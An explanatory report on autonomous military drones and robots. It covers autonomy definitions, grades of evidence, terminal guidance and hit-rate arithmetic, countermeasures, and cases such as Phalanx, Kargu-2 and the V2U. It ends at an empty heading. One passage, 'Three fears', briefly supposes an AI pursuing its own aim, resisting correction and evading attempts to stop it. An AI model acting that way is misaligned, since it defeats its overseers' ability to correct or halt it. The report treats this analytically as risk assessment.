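# The capabilities of deployed military and general-purpose robots

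## What counts as an autonomous robot, and what do people fear it could do?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, controlled by software, a person, or both. Armed forces use robots that fly, drive and sail, especially drones, to watch an enemy, carry supplies and attack. Companies also build general-purpose robots, which can learn many physical tasks, whereas an ordinary industrial robot does the one job its engineers built it for. General-purpose robots with a roughly human shape are called humanoids.

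Manufacturers, officials and journalists use "autonomous" to mean very different things. The word may describe a drone that holds its height while a pilot steers, or a weapon that finds its own targets. Much of the disagreement about what robots can do is about how much of the job a person still does.

### One drone mission, step by step

In remote operation, a person controls the machine from a distance. The pilot of an FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that often carries an explosive charge, sees through its camera and usually steers it by radio. In automation, the machine performs a task by following a fixed rule, such as holding an altitude or flying to preset coordinates. In autonomy, what the machine senses determines what it does next, and its operator may not know beforehand what that will be. The line between automation and autonomy is blurry, and one drone can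 combine all three, so it helps to ask whether a person or the machine does each part of a given mission.

Soldiers call the steps of such a mission the kill chain. CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes it as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target (CNAS 2021). A check of the result usually follows. Suppose the target is a truck.

| Step | Remotely operated FPV drone | FPV drone with terminal guidance | Autonomous weapon |
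|---|---|---|---|
| Find | The crew of a scout drone spots the truck on video | The crew of a scout drone spots the truck on video | Software searches the camera image, in an area a person chose |
| Identify | A person judges that the truck is military | A person judges, perhaps with help from recognition software | Software matches the image to a type of target |
| Decide | A commander orders the attack | A commander orders the attack and the pilot marks the truck on a screen | Software picks the truck and no person approves |
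| Strike | The pilot steers until impact | Software steers the last stretch | Software steers all the way |
| Check | The crew of another drone looks at the wreck | The crew of another drone looks at the wreck | Another crew looks, if one is nearby |

The systems in the left-hand column need a lot of people. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people for one FPV drone strike: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the decision. These systems also depend on a radio link. Jamming, hills or distance can cut it, and most drones then crash or drift off course. Terminal guidance, in the middle column, is one solution, because the software can finish the attack after the pilot has lost the video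 feed.

The middle and right-hand columns differ mainly in whether the robot has a part in choosing whom it hits. A drone can fly itself very well and still have no part in that choice.

### The American definition

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Selecting means identifying a particular target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, noted that "human" had been removed. The change makes little difference, since the glossary defines an operator as a person. The wording may change again, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department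 90 days from June 2026 to issue an update.

This definition depends on what the weapon does, not on its appearance or internal workings. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) makes the same point about the international debate, noting that a remotely operated drone may leave every targeting decision to a person, while some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence at all. A defensive gun that fires at anything approaching above a certain speed could qualify, though in everyday language it is only automatic. A land mine arguably could too, but the department explicitly excludes mines.

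Because the definition includes the word "can", a weapon with a mode in which it picks its own targets meets it even if the crew approves every shot. A report about what a machine can do is poor evidence of what its users allow it to do, and the reverse is also true.

The department's next category down is the semi-autonomous weapon, which is supposed to attack only what an operator has selected. The weapon may do nearly everything else, including tracking and identifying possible targets, alerting the operator to them, ranking those selected, timing the shot, and homing in at the end. Even a "fire and forget" missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew uses tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. Such a missile might be able to hit the wrong tank, but it stays in this category because of what its crew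 intends and how they use it.

The operator also need not choose each target individually. Selecting a "specific target group" is enough, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, although a model of tank is too general. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a case where this rule is hard to apply. A brigade sends a swarm of drones that coordinate with each other against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby that supposedly belonged to the formation, Tan thinks the chain of human judgment has arguably broken, and the directive does not settle whether a person selected those targets.

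Two more familiar terms are "human in the loop," meaning a person must approve each attack before it happens, and "human on the loop," meaning the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a June 2026 Bloomberg report, a revised American targeting manual similarly distinguishes systems in which a human initiates actions from those in which AI initiates them under human monitoring.

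The two sets of terms do not match exactly. The directive calls a weapon with a human on the loop an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, so it still counts as autonomous even though a person can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon usually has a human in the loop, but loosely, since one decision to attack a tank formation may lead to a dozen hits. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. The quoted phrase has no agreed definition, and Tan cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats described it as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

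### When software picks the target

Definitions of autonomous weapons work reasonably well for a single physical weapon, but they are harder to apply to targeting software, which gathers intelligence and proposes or ranks targets. For example, a program on a server might compare video from fifty scout drones, pick out a truck and send its coordinates to a simple attack drone, which flies there and explodes. The attack drone did not select the target, but if no person approved the coordinates, the system as a whole selected and attacked a target without further human intervention.

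The directive applies to guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", and the department refers readers to a separate dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system". Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service, along with legal review and testing. These requirements do not apply to software that falls outside the definition.

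Bondar and Mande would close the gap by counting as an autonomous weapon any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software commanding one. They argue that the directive's test is who selects and engages targets, and that software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike already does this or soon will. Without the broader definition, in their view, the rules on testing and accountability would not apply where the lethal decision is made.

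The argument is persuasive for the server and its truck, but the proposed definition would still exclude a program that ranks targets for a person to approve, even if that person checks them carelessly. Elsewhere, CSIS is much broader and includes any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That might include a program that only reports where the enemy is, and it is hard to see how reviewers could handle so many cases.

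Tan prefers to keep and clarify the existing categories, but sees the same pressure growing. Scale AI, which sells AI services to the military, has described agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation in succession, and Tan finds it unclear which category these would fall into. The Pentagon says, in a statement reproduced by NDTV, that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If that is accurate, its present software would fall outside even an extended definition, and the argument is mostly about future systems.

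### Five grades of evidence

A definition of autonomy settles what a claim means, but not whether it is true. Even careful writers can be inconsistent about whether fully autonomous systems have been fielded. Bondar and Mande write that, despite the marketing, no one has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, though they think a Russian model, the V2U, comes closest. Some pages later, they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. A five-step scale makes claims about robots easier to compare.

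1. Announced. A company or a ministry has stated that a machine will do something. This is evidence of intent, and sometimes of money. Tan mentions Project Whiplash, a reported American effort to build autonomous armed jet skis. Its existence tells us nothing about whether a jet ski can distinguish a warship from a ferry.

2. Demonstrated by its maker. The machine has done the thing at least once. But the maker chose the place, the task and the footage, and may have discarded any number of failed attempts. Unless the maker states otherwise and shows it, a person outside the picture may have been steering.

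3. Tested under common conditions. Different machines face the same tasks under the same rules, and somebody counts the failures. This yields a success rate and a fair comparison. It does not show how the machine would do elsewhere. For weapons the gap is especially wide, because an enemy adapts, and the Defense Department accordingly asks for tests against adversaries who take realistic countermeasures.

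4. Used in the field. Soldiers or paying customers have put the machine to real work, so it can function at least sometimes amid mud, bad weather or enemy fire. How often it succeeds may remain unknown, and so may the human share of the work: Anews cautions that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. The word "fielded" needs care as well. In the directive it covers a weapon that the military has only made available for operations, which may never have attacked anything.

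5. Used routinely at scale. Many people rely on the machine month after month, which is good evidence that it is worth its cost to them, failures included. It is weak evidence of accuracy, since an army can put up with many misses from a cheap weapon. Nor does it establish autonomy. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, by CSIS's figures, and a typical strike still has a pilot for each drone.

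The scale applies to individual abilities, so one product can be at several steps at once. A drone's flight may be routine while its target selection has been shown only in a promotional video. Machines also do not always go through the steps in order. Wartime armies in particular may send a weapon to the front that nobody has tested against its rivals.

Field use also produces reliable numbers only if someone collects them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some of the 10 identify targets automatically. Officials on six projects said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system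 after deployment.

### Three fears

The first fear is that people will use autonomous weapons to kill cheaply and in large numbers. In this scenario, the machines do what their owners want. The owners might be states, but the UN human rights office, as Anews reports, warns that such weapons could also become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations. To kill on this scale, the weapons would have to find and recognise people, or the vehicles and buildings they are in, without a pilot for each weapon, and reach these targets despite jamming and defences. Somebody would also have to make the weapons cheaply by the thousand, and a small crew would have to be able to prepare and launch them.

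A second fear is that autonomous weapons will repeat the same error many times. When one soldier misjudges a target, the next may judge better, but copies of the same software will tend to fail in the same way whenever they are given the same misleading image. Faster targeting also produces more mistakes. At an error rate of 1%, a staff that approves 20 targets a day makes a mistake every five days on average, while one that approves 2,000 makes 20 mistakes a day. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, lists indiscriminate attacks and algorithmic bias among the dangers, and KJZZ mentions researchers who worry about wars that escalate quickly. Software needs rather little ability to cause these errors. It has to be good enough for armies to adopt it widely and too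 fast for people to check properly. It doesn't have to fire anything itself if those people approve whatever it proposes.

The third fear is that machines will act without their operators, or against them. An outsider might take control of a robot, but would need access to its radio link, software updates or suppliers. A weapon might malfunction and keep attacking, but only if it can select targets without a link to its operator and the stop command fails or never arrives. The Department of Defense plans for both, with rules on tampering, cyber-attack and "unanticipated emergent behavior". In the most drastic version, an AI system pursues its own aim and resists correction. It would need to plan over long periods, notice attempts to stop it and get round them. To keep operating in the physical world, it would also need robots that can move, handle objects, and obtain power, repairs and ammunition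 without human help.

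## How does a drone hit a target without a pilot, and how often does it succeed?

Killing cheaply on a large scale would require weapons that reach their targets despite jamming and without a skilled pilot for each one. Small attack drones in Ukraine can already do part of this. On both sides, a person typically chooses the target and software flies the drone for the last stretch. The method is fairly simple, but its success rate is hard to establish because most published hit rates come from people who make or use the drones.

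### From lock to impact

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv of a drone with a guidance unit from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that supplies dozens of military units. A pilot flew the unarmed drone and picked out a car that an employee was driving down a dirt road. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. On the front line, the drone would carry explosives and the software would take over for the last 500 metres.

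This was a demonstration in which the maker chose the field and the car, but soldiers use much the same procedure in combat. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, describes the combat procedure.

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds the target in the video and marks it. Some systems enlarge part of the picture so that the pilot can check what is there.
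2. Software follows the target from one camera image to the next. In The Fourth Law's module one algorithm tracks the target's movement, while a neural network keeps redrawing its outline.
3. Another algorithm steers. When the target drifts towards one side of the image, the drone turns that way, and it keeps correcting until impact. This also compensates for gusts of wind.
4. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues, since the camera and the computer are both on board. While the link lasts, the pilot can still make small adjustments, for instance to aim at the thinnest armour on a tank.

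Armies buy the software mainly because it lets a drone continue its attack after losing its radio link to the pilot. According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that locks on from 500 metres no longer needs its radio when it reaches the interference. The software also removes the delay in an FPV pilot's picture, which can lag by two or three seconds, long enough for a truck doing 60 km/h to travel 33 to 50 metres.

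Links fail for other reasons too. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays an August 2026 Business Insider report, cites Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment. His example is the Hornet, a medium-range attack drone that its operator controls through a Starlink satellite terminal. When the drone dives steeply, its antenna can lose the satellite, but the target lock lets it finish the attack.

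The drawback is that the pilot cannot call off the attack once the link breaks, even if a bus pulls up beside the truck in the final seconds. A human in the loop approved the target before then. Makers can design for a lost link. Origin Robotics, a Latvian company that supplies Ukraine, builds an interceptor drone that destroys itself when its link breaks.

None of this requires very advanced AI. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the pilot's lock on a target to the focus tracking that decent digital cameras have had for years. The Fourth Law's module cost only $50 to $100 when CSIS wrote about it.

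### Following a shape or recognising a truck

Software can follow an object without classifying it, as it does on Russia's Molniya, a fixed-wing attack drone made largely of foam and plywood. Bondar (2026) explains in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that once the operator has locked on, the software picks out a moving object that contrasts with its background and corrects the flight path towards it. The operator, who may be mistaken, judges whether the object is a tank, a van or a tractor before locking on.

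This approach needs little computing power, which keeps the drone cheap. The first Molniya reportedly cost about $300, while the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition with similar abilities, is commonly estimated to cost $50,000. According to Bondar, every mass-produced version of the Molniya now comes with this basic guidance. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets in September 2025. Terminal guidance on the Molniya therefore ranks at the top of the five-step scale of evidence, although the launch figures do not show how many drones hit their targets.

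Such tracking can fail when the target's appearance changes. If a truck drives through a shadow or behind a line of trees, the software may be unable to tell the pixels it was following from the background. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that one of the biggest changes in the company's newer software is that it can recognise a target again as it passes through shadows and treelines.

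To find a target without a pilot, a drone uses automatic target recognition. Developers train a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures until it can sort objects into broad categories, such as "military truck" or "person". In flight, the software scans the camera image for objects of interest, classifies them and tracks them. It can also point out a vehicle that a tired pilot would miss, and find a target again after losing it. CSIS found that the typical recognition range in combat had grown from 300 metres to about 1 km, with 2 km possible in ideal conditions. These figures do not measure how often the software misses or misidentifies vehicles.

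One product in the CSIS study, a soap-sized module called ZIR, can distinguish infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks. According to CSIS, it locks on from 1 km away and strikes to within about 90 cm, even when the target is moving at up to 64 km/h. But identifying the type of target doesn't establish that it is legitimate, since a minivan may carry soldiers or a family. Bondar told Kyiv Independent that the software can distinguish a tank from a human, but that nobody has worked out how to distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Part of the problem is the training data, because Ukraine has collected an enormous amount of video but mostly with cheap analogue cameras.

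In the usual sequence, as Bondar reconstructs it, a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where the crew selects the target and passes its coordinates and picture to the Lancet. The evidence conflicts on whether a person or software steers the Lancet at the end. Its maker, ZALA Aero, advertises improved recognition and guidance, and a Lancet operator described in an interview an AI feature called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. But when ZALA publicised Lancet strikes on fast Ukrainian naval drones, Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked like those of a human pilot.

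The distinction between the cheap tracker and the more expensive classifier may not last. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia AI computer and readable object-recognition software in the wreckage after a strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) identifies the drone as a Molniya. If that is correct, at least some Molniyas now carry far more capable software than the version Bondar described in April. On the Ukrainian side, LB.ua mentions the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, which can pick out a particular kind of target from a stored library, lock on and attack with or without a pilot.

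### Getting there without satellites

Terminal guidance starts only when the target is in view. The drone must first reach the right area, and jamming can block satellite navigation as well as the pilot's link.

The simplest remedy for jamming is cruise control. One widely used Ukrainian guidance system lets the pilot fix the drone's altitude, speed and direction so that it flies straight through the jammed zone. This works only if the zone is narrow enough and nothing is in the way.

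A more capable drone works out where it is by comparing its camera images with satellite pictures stored on board. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles used image matching in the 1980s. The equipment has since become small and cheap enough for drones. A drone can also estimate its own movement from the way the ground shifts between images, a technique called visual odometry. However, small errors accumulate over a long flight, and the camera needs enough distinct features to follow. The American manufacturer Skydio could at first use its version only below 30 metres, but later extended the limit to 300 metres.

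Ukraine's long-range drones rely heavily on such methods. CSIS describes flights with more than 1,000 preset waypoints, through a belt of jammers about 60 km wide along the Russian border. At the time of the study, operators still flew the final approach of the Lyutyi, one of the most successful models, mainly by hand, and analysts gave each operator a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages. Irina Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the company matches images with a map to make the final correction, but that a person should still make the final decision. An expert in the same article warns that an error on a 200 km flight without contact could make the drone a danger to friendly forces or civilians.

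### From one hit in seven to three in four

In March 2025, CSIS reported estimates from interviewees at several Ukrainian military organisations and companies. They agreed that what CSIS calls autonomous navigation, including guidance in the last stretch of flight, had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimate is well over a year old, and both the software and the countermeasures have changed since, but it still shows why armies wanted the technology.

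Suppose a commander wants a 90% chance of hitting a truck at least once. If each drone hits with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n drones miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a hit rate of 15%, the commander needs 15 drones, because 14 give only an 89.7% chance of at least one hit. At a hit rate of 75%, two drones are enough, with a chance of about 94%.

CSIS also says that one or two drones with the new guidance can do what used to take eight or nine, which is roughly consistent with its other figures. By the same arithmetic, eight or nine drones that each have a 15% chance of hitting have a 73–77% chance of at least one hit, about the same as a single drone with a 75% chance.

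CSIS's summary that strikes became "three to four times more likely to succeed" fits the figures less well, because a rise from 15% to 75% is fivefold. The smaller multiple is right only if the old rate was near 20%. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Ordinary FPV missions succeeded 10–15% of the time, but highly skilled pilots managed 30–50%, so the software would less than triple their hit rate at best. Much of its value is that it lets an average soldier hit targets more often than an expert could by hand.

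It is also optimistic to assume that each drone hits or misses independently of the others. If guidance worked perfectly on three days out of four and failed completely on the fourth because of fog, the hit rate would still be 75%. But sending more drones would no longer help, because the first would hit on a clear day and all of them would miss in fog. Real failures are probably somewhere between fully independent and fully shared, so the chance that at least one of two drones hits will often be lower than the calculated 94%.

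Azhnyuk gave a similar figure to the Kyiv Independent, saying that preliminary results from one brigade that uses The Fourth Law's products show the hit rate rising from 20% to 80%. These results give only limited support to the CSIS figure, because they cover a single brigade and Azhnyuk, who sells the product, was also among the people CSIS interviewed.

### The September 2026 trial

Better evidence came in September 2026, when the Ukrainian defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed body that supports defence technology, gave seven companies' drones the same test. According to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* (2026), each drone had to fly 2 km, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The drones were multirotors of more than 10 inches that could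 carry at least 2 kg. Each team had up to three attempts and passed if it hit the vehicle at least twice. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for procurement.

This is a test under common conditions on the scale of evidence, and the ministry calls it the first large one of its kind. It shows that several manufacturers can do what The Fourth Law showed NPR more than once. It is a crude measurement of accuracy. A drone that hits half the time passes half the time, because four of the eight equally likely sequences of hits and misses in three flights contain at least two hits. The table gives the chance of passing at other hit rates and the number of drones needed for a 90% chance of at least one hit.

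| True hit rate | Drones needed for a 90% chance of a hit | Chance of passing a two-of-three test |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | 6% |
| 30% | 7 | 22% |
| 50% | 4 | 50% |
| 75% | 2 | 84% |
| 90% | 1 | 97% |

Six passes out of seven are better evidence of the typical hit rate than any single pass. If all seven products hit half the time, six or more would pass in only about one in 16 such trials. A typical hit rate of around 75% fits the result well, but 60% is also quite possible, since six or more would then pass in nearly a quarter of trials. If every team used all three attempts, the drones hit between 12 and 19 times in 21 flights, or 57% to 90% of the time. A buyer would want many more test flights before choosing among the six.

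The published conditions do not mention jamming, camouflage, decoys or bad weather. It is also unclear from them how much the pilot helped to find the vehicle before the software locked on. Teams knew the kind of target in advance and were not under fire.

The ministry also announced that hits by AI-guided drones had increased tenfold since the beginning of 2026, a figure that Defense Daily repeats. Censor.NET's account gives no absolute number, so the increase could be from 100 hits a month to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000. The increase also doesn't show that the drones have become more accurate, because ten times as many launches at the same hit rate would produce the same result.

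The tenfold rise implies that AI guidance accounted for at most a tenth of drone hits at the start of the year, unless total hits also grew a great deal. Yet Kyiv Independent describes AI as fairly standard on FPV drones, and Censor.NET mentions more than 70 models of AI-based systems in Ukrainian use. Perhaps many drones carried the software but pilots seldom used it, or perhaps the ministry counts only the more advanced kinds. Kakissis (2026) reports in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds, and that Azhnyuk expects it to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026. Even after a tenfold rise, pilots may still steer most drones until impact.

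### Paint, decoys and rain

By June 2026, Russian forces had begun to paint vivid stripes on military vehicles. Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) explains how this can confuse AI drones. Todd Humphreys, who works at the University of Texas lab, says the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the images on which developers trained the classifier. Developers can retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, but Russian crews can then change the pattern. Humphreys therefore expects any one paint job to work only briefly.

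Stripes should matter less to a simple tracker like the Molniya's, which isn't trained to recognize categories of objects. Bold contrast might even make a vehicle easier to follow. Ordinary camouflage makes the vehicle harder for the pilot to spot and for the tracker to follow. No single disguise works best against every kind of guidance, and a driver rarely knows which kind a drone overhead is using.

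Both armies also put out decoys, including inflatable tanks and dummy artillery. CSIS lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing problems for automatic target recognition, but elsewhere it says the software can spot fakes that fool the human eye. Both claims could be true of different decoys, since a classifier may learn to recognize one inflatable tank after seeing it often enough but still mistake a new model for a real tank. A thermal camera can help, because a real vehicle that has been running recently gives off heat. A contrast tracker doesn't distinguish decoys from real targets, so it will follow either if the pilot marks it.

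A new paint scheme or decoy is likely to defeat every copy of a classifier until the developers update it, so a dozen drones can miss for the same reason, as they can in fog. These errors usually only waste drones, but they are more dangerous when the classifier repeatedly mistakes something harmless for a target.

Bad weather can stop any system that depends on a camera from working. Fog, snow and darkness all reduce what a camera can pick up, and other sensors such as radar have their own limits. The Kyiv Independent describes a test in western Ukraine in which a reconnaissance drone worth about a million dollars photographed a parked car from every angle and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, the D4, which had to find the car by itself. Light rain began soon after launch, blurred the D4's camera and sent it off course for some 20 minutes. The drone eventually corrected its course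 and found the car without help from the operators. The test counts as a success, but in a war the delay would give the car time to leave and the defenders time to shoot down the drone.

### What a hit rate counts

A hit rate depends on which drones count as attempts. Suppose 100 drones are launched, 60 lock onto a target and 48 of those hit it. A manufacturer can truthfully report an 80% hit rate by counting only the drones that locked on, although only 48% of those launched hit a target. The other 40 may have crashed, been jammed on the way or found no target. CSIS reports a success rate for "target engagement" but doesn't make clear whether it counts such early losses. The Brave1 trial is clearer on this point because each attempt included the 2 km flight.

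Crews also decide when to use the software. The pilot must see a target to lock on, so guided attacks will tend to happen in better visibility and against vehicles in the open. If the comparison group includes pilots flying by hand in fog or through trees, the easier conditions will make the software look more effective than it is. A fair comparison would randomly assign drones with and without guidance to similar missions, which few brigades would do during a war. Companies have reason to publicise their best results. Bondar, interviewed by the Kyiv Independent, suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

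The meaning of a hit also varies. Drone operators told CSIS that they expect guided drones to strike within a "reasonable" radius, which probably means hitting the tank but perhaps not the weak point that would destroy it. A strike on an inflatable tank may be counted as a success, because the drone hit what the pilot marked. Some impressive percentages measure something other than the hit rate. The Lyutyi is reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, but that figure leaves out its failed attacks, and there may have been many. In June 2026 the ministry announced that a company had automated 95% of an interceptor drone's attack, which is the share of the work that the software does. UNIAN, which reports the claim, adds that a person still chooses the target and orders the attack.

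Terminal guidance exists mainly for attacks in which jamming cuts the pilot's link and software has to steer the drone the rest of the way. The success rate of these attacks is the hardest to measure, because the pilot's video ends too and the crew learns what happened only if another drone is watching. If a pilot steers the drone all the way in, the video usually shows how close it came.

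## Has any weapon chosen and attacked targets by itself?

Some weapons have done so for decades, though only against a narrow range of targets. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy put into service in 1980, defends ships against missiles. Its radar searches the sky, and its software checks whether each object is fast enough and heading close enough to the ship to be a threat. In automatic mode, the gun then fires without an order and tracks its bullets to correct its aim. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett was in automatic mode when the battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses missile radars. The gun mistakenly targeted the chaff, and its bullets hit the Missouri.

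Navies accept such guns because the task requires so little judgment. A Phalanx protects only its own ship, its range is about a mile, and few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. The crew is nearby and can switch it off. The American directive on autonomous weapons exempts supervised defences of this kind from its senior review, provided they target objects, not people.

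Israel's Harpy is more autonomous. It is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that can wait over an area before attacking. After launch it circles for hours, compares the radio signals it receives with a stored list of radar types, and dives on a match without a person approving that particular radar. Harpy is unlikely to mistake a truck or a pedestrian for an air-defence radar, because neither transmits like one. But it can't detect whether the radar is beside a block of flats, and the enemy can often avoid the attack by switching the radar off.

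Most of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns machines that use a camera to pick out a truck or a person on a road or in a village.

### Libya in 2020

For several years the best-known candidate was the Kargu-2, a small rotor-driven loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts described fighting in Libya the year before, when Turkish-backed government forces drove back troops commanded by Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

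Many news outlets reported this as the first time a robot had hunted people on its own, but the panel described no particular attack in which a Kargu-2 picked its target, and it did not state that one had killed anybody. Its sentence about the convoys also covered larger armed drones that pilots fly remotely. A crew may never have switched on the ability that the panel described. If a pilot had marked a truck before the link failed, a Kargu-2 with terminal guidance would also have attacked without a data link. The word "find" suggests more autonomy than that, but the panel published no flight log or software to support it.

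STM's chief executive said later in 2021 that the drone cannot attack until an operator presses a button. The company had an interest in saying this, and the statement describes how operators are meant to use the drone, not what happened in Libya.

### What Ukrainian specialists found in the V2U

The physical evidence is better for the V2U, a small winged attack drone. Russia has used it in combat since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Bondar says it has a warhead of up to 3 kg and a range of 40–60 km, or more than 100 km with a petrol engine. It carries a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer reportedly runs YOLOv5, a publicly available neural network for finding objects in pictures.

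Such a network gives each object it finds a label and a confidence score. Bondar writes that the V2U recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion rather than by category, which is odd because YOLOv5 normally labels objects by category. To select a target, the drone also needs a rule, such as attacking the vehicle with the highest score above 60%. Investigators who recover the network can work out what the drone recognises, but they need the rule to know what it would attack.

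The main evidence that the V2U has chosen and attacked targets by itself is that some intercepted V2Us had no link to a pilot. Those that Ukrainians intercepted in June and July 2025 contained LTE modems, which connect to mobile phone networks. Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026) reports that the modem used a Ukrainian operator's SIM card and let a pilot fly the drone through its camera. According to Bondar, the V2Us intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external link. The change probably began earlier, since Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, said in September 2025 that he had already seen a third V2U without a modem.

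Nobody can steer a drone without a modem after launch, approve its target or call it off. Nobody steers a cruise missile that flies to fixed coordinates either, so a missing modem does not show whether a person chose the target before launch or software chose it afterwards. Either was possible when a V2U hit an industrial area of Kharkiv on 1 January 2026. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*, Beskrestnov attributes the May 2026 attacks on petrol stations in Kharkiv to AI-driven V2Us. A person could have chosen those targets too, because petrol stations do not move and planners can enter their locations in advance.

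The use of a Jetson Orin computer makes it more likely that software selects the drone's targets. The Molfar Intelligence Institute notes that a Raspberry Pi, a much simpler computer the size of a credit card, is enough to navigate by camera, and that similar hardware can steer a drone at a target that an operator has marked. The Jetson Orin can also detect and classify possible targets, and engineers who put one in an expendable drone presumably wanted that ability.

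### Formations and painted wings

V2Us reportedly fly in groups of six or seven, at staggered heights. Bondar says that if air defences destroy one, the others take evasive action and then regroup. The drones have distinctive wing markings, and Bondar suggests that each drone uses its camera to tell its neighbours apart by these markings, which would let the group coordinate without radio.

Bondar acknowledges that this is an inference. It is reasonable, but the markings might only help people tell the drones apart on the ground or in test footage. The drones could fly in formation by following preset routes at different heights. The evasion and regrouping would be much harder to preset, so good recordings of those manoeuvres would be stronger evidence than photographs of the paint.

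### Seven drones in May 2025

In May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then made coordinated attacks. Bondar, citing a Ukrainian news site, treats the incident as evidence that the drones selected their own targets and made decisions as a group.

V2Us that Ukraine recovered in the following two months still had modems, which weakens this reading. A pilot with a video feed could have noticed the crowd, kept the drones circling while deciding what to do, and then sent them in. Seven drones would be a lot for one pilot, but there may have been several pilots, or one may have steered a lead drone that the others followed. But the modems may have played no part in the attack, since Beskrestnov said only that they were there "for some purposes".

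A mission file from an unexploded drone or an intercepted order could show that the drones had left their planned mission, but a witness on the ground could not tell, having seen only that they circled and dived. Even if software did choose the targets, the attack need not show a group decision, since seven drones running the same program could each have picked the same crowd separately.

Bondar's later comments also suggest caution. In August 2026, Bondar told the New York Times that a strike that July would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. So either nobody died in May 2025, or the evidence that the drones acted by themselves was too weak to count.

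### "Likely fielded" in April, "no one" in July

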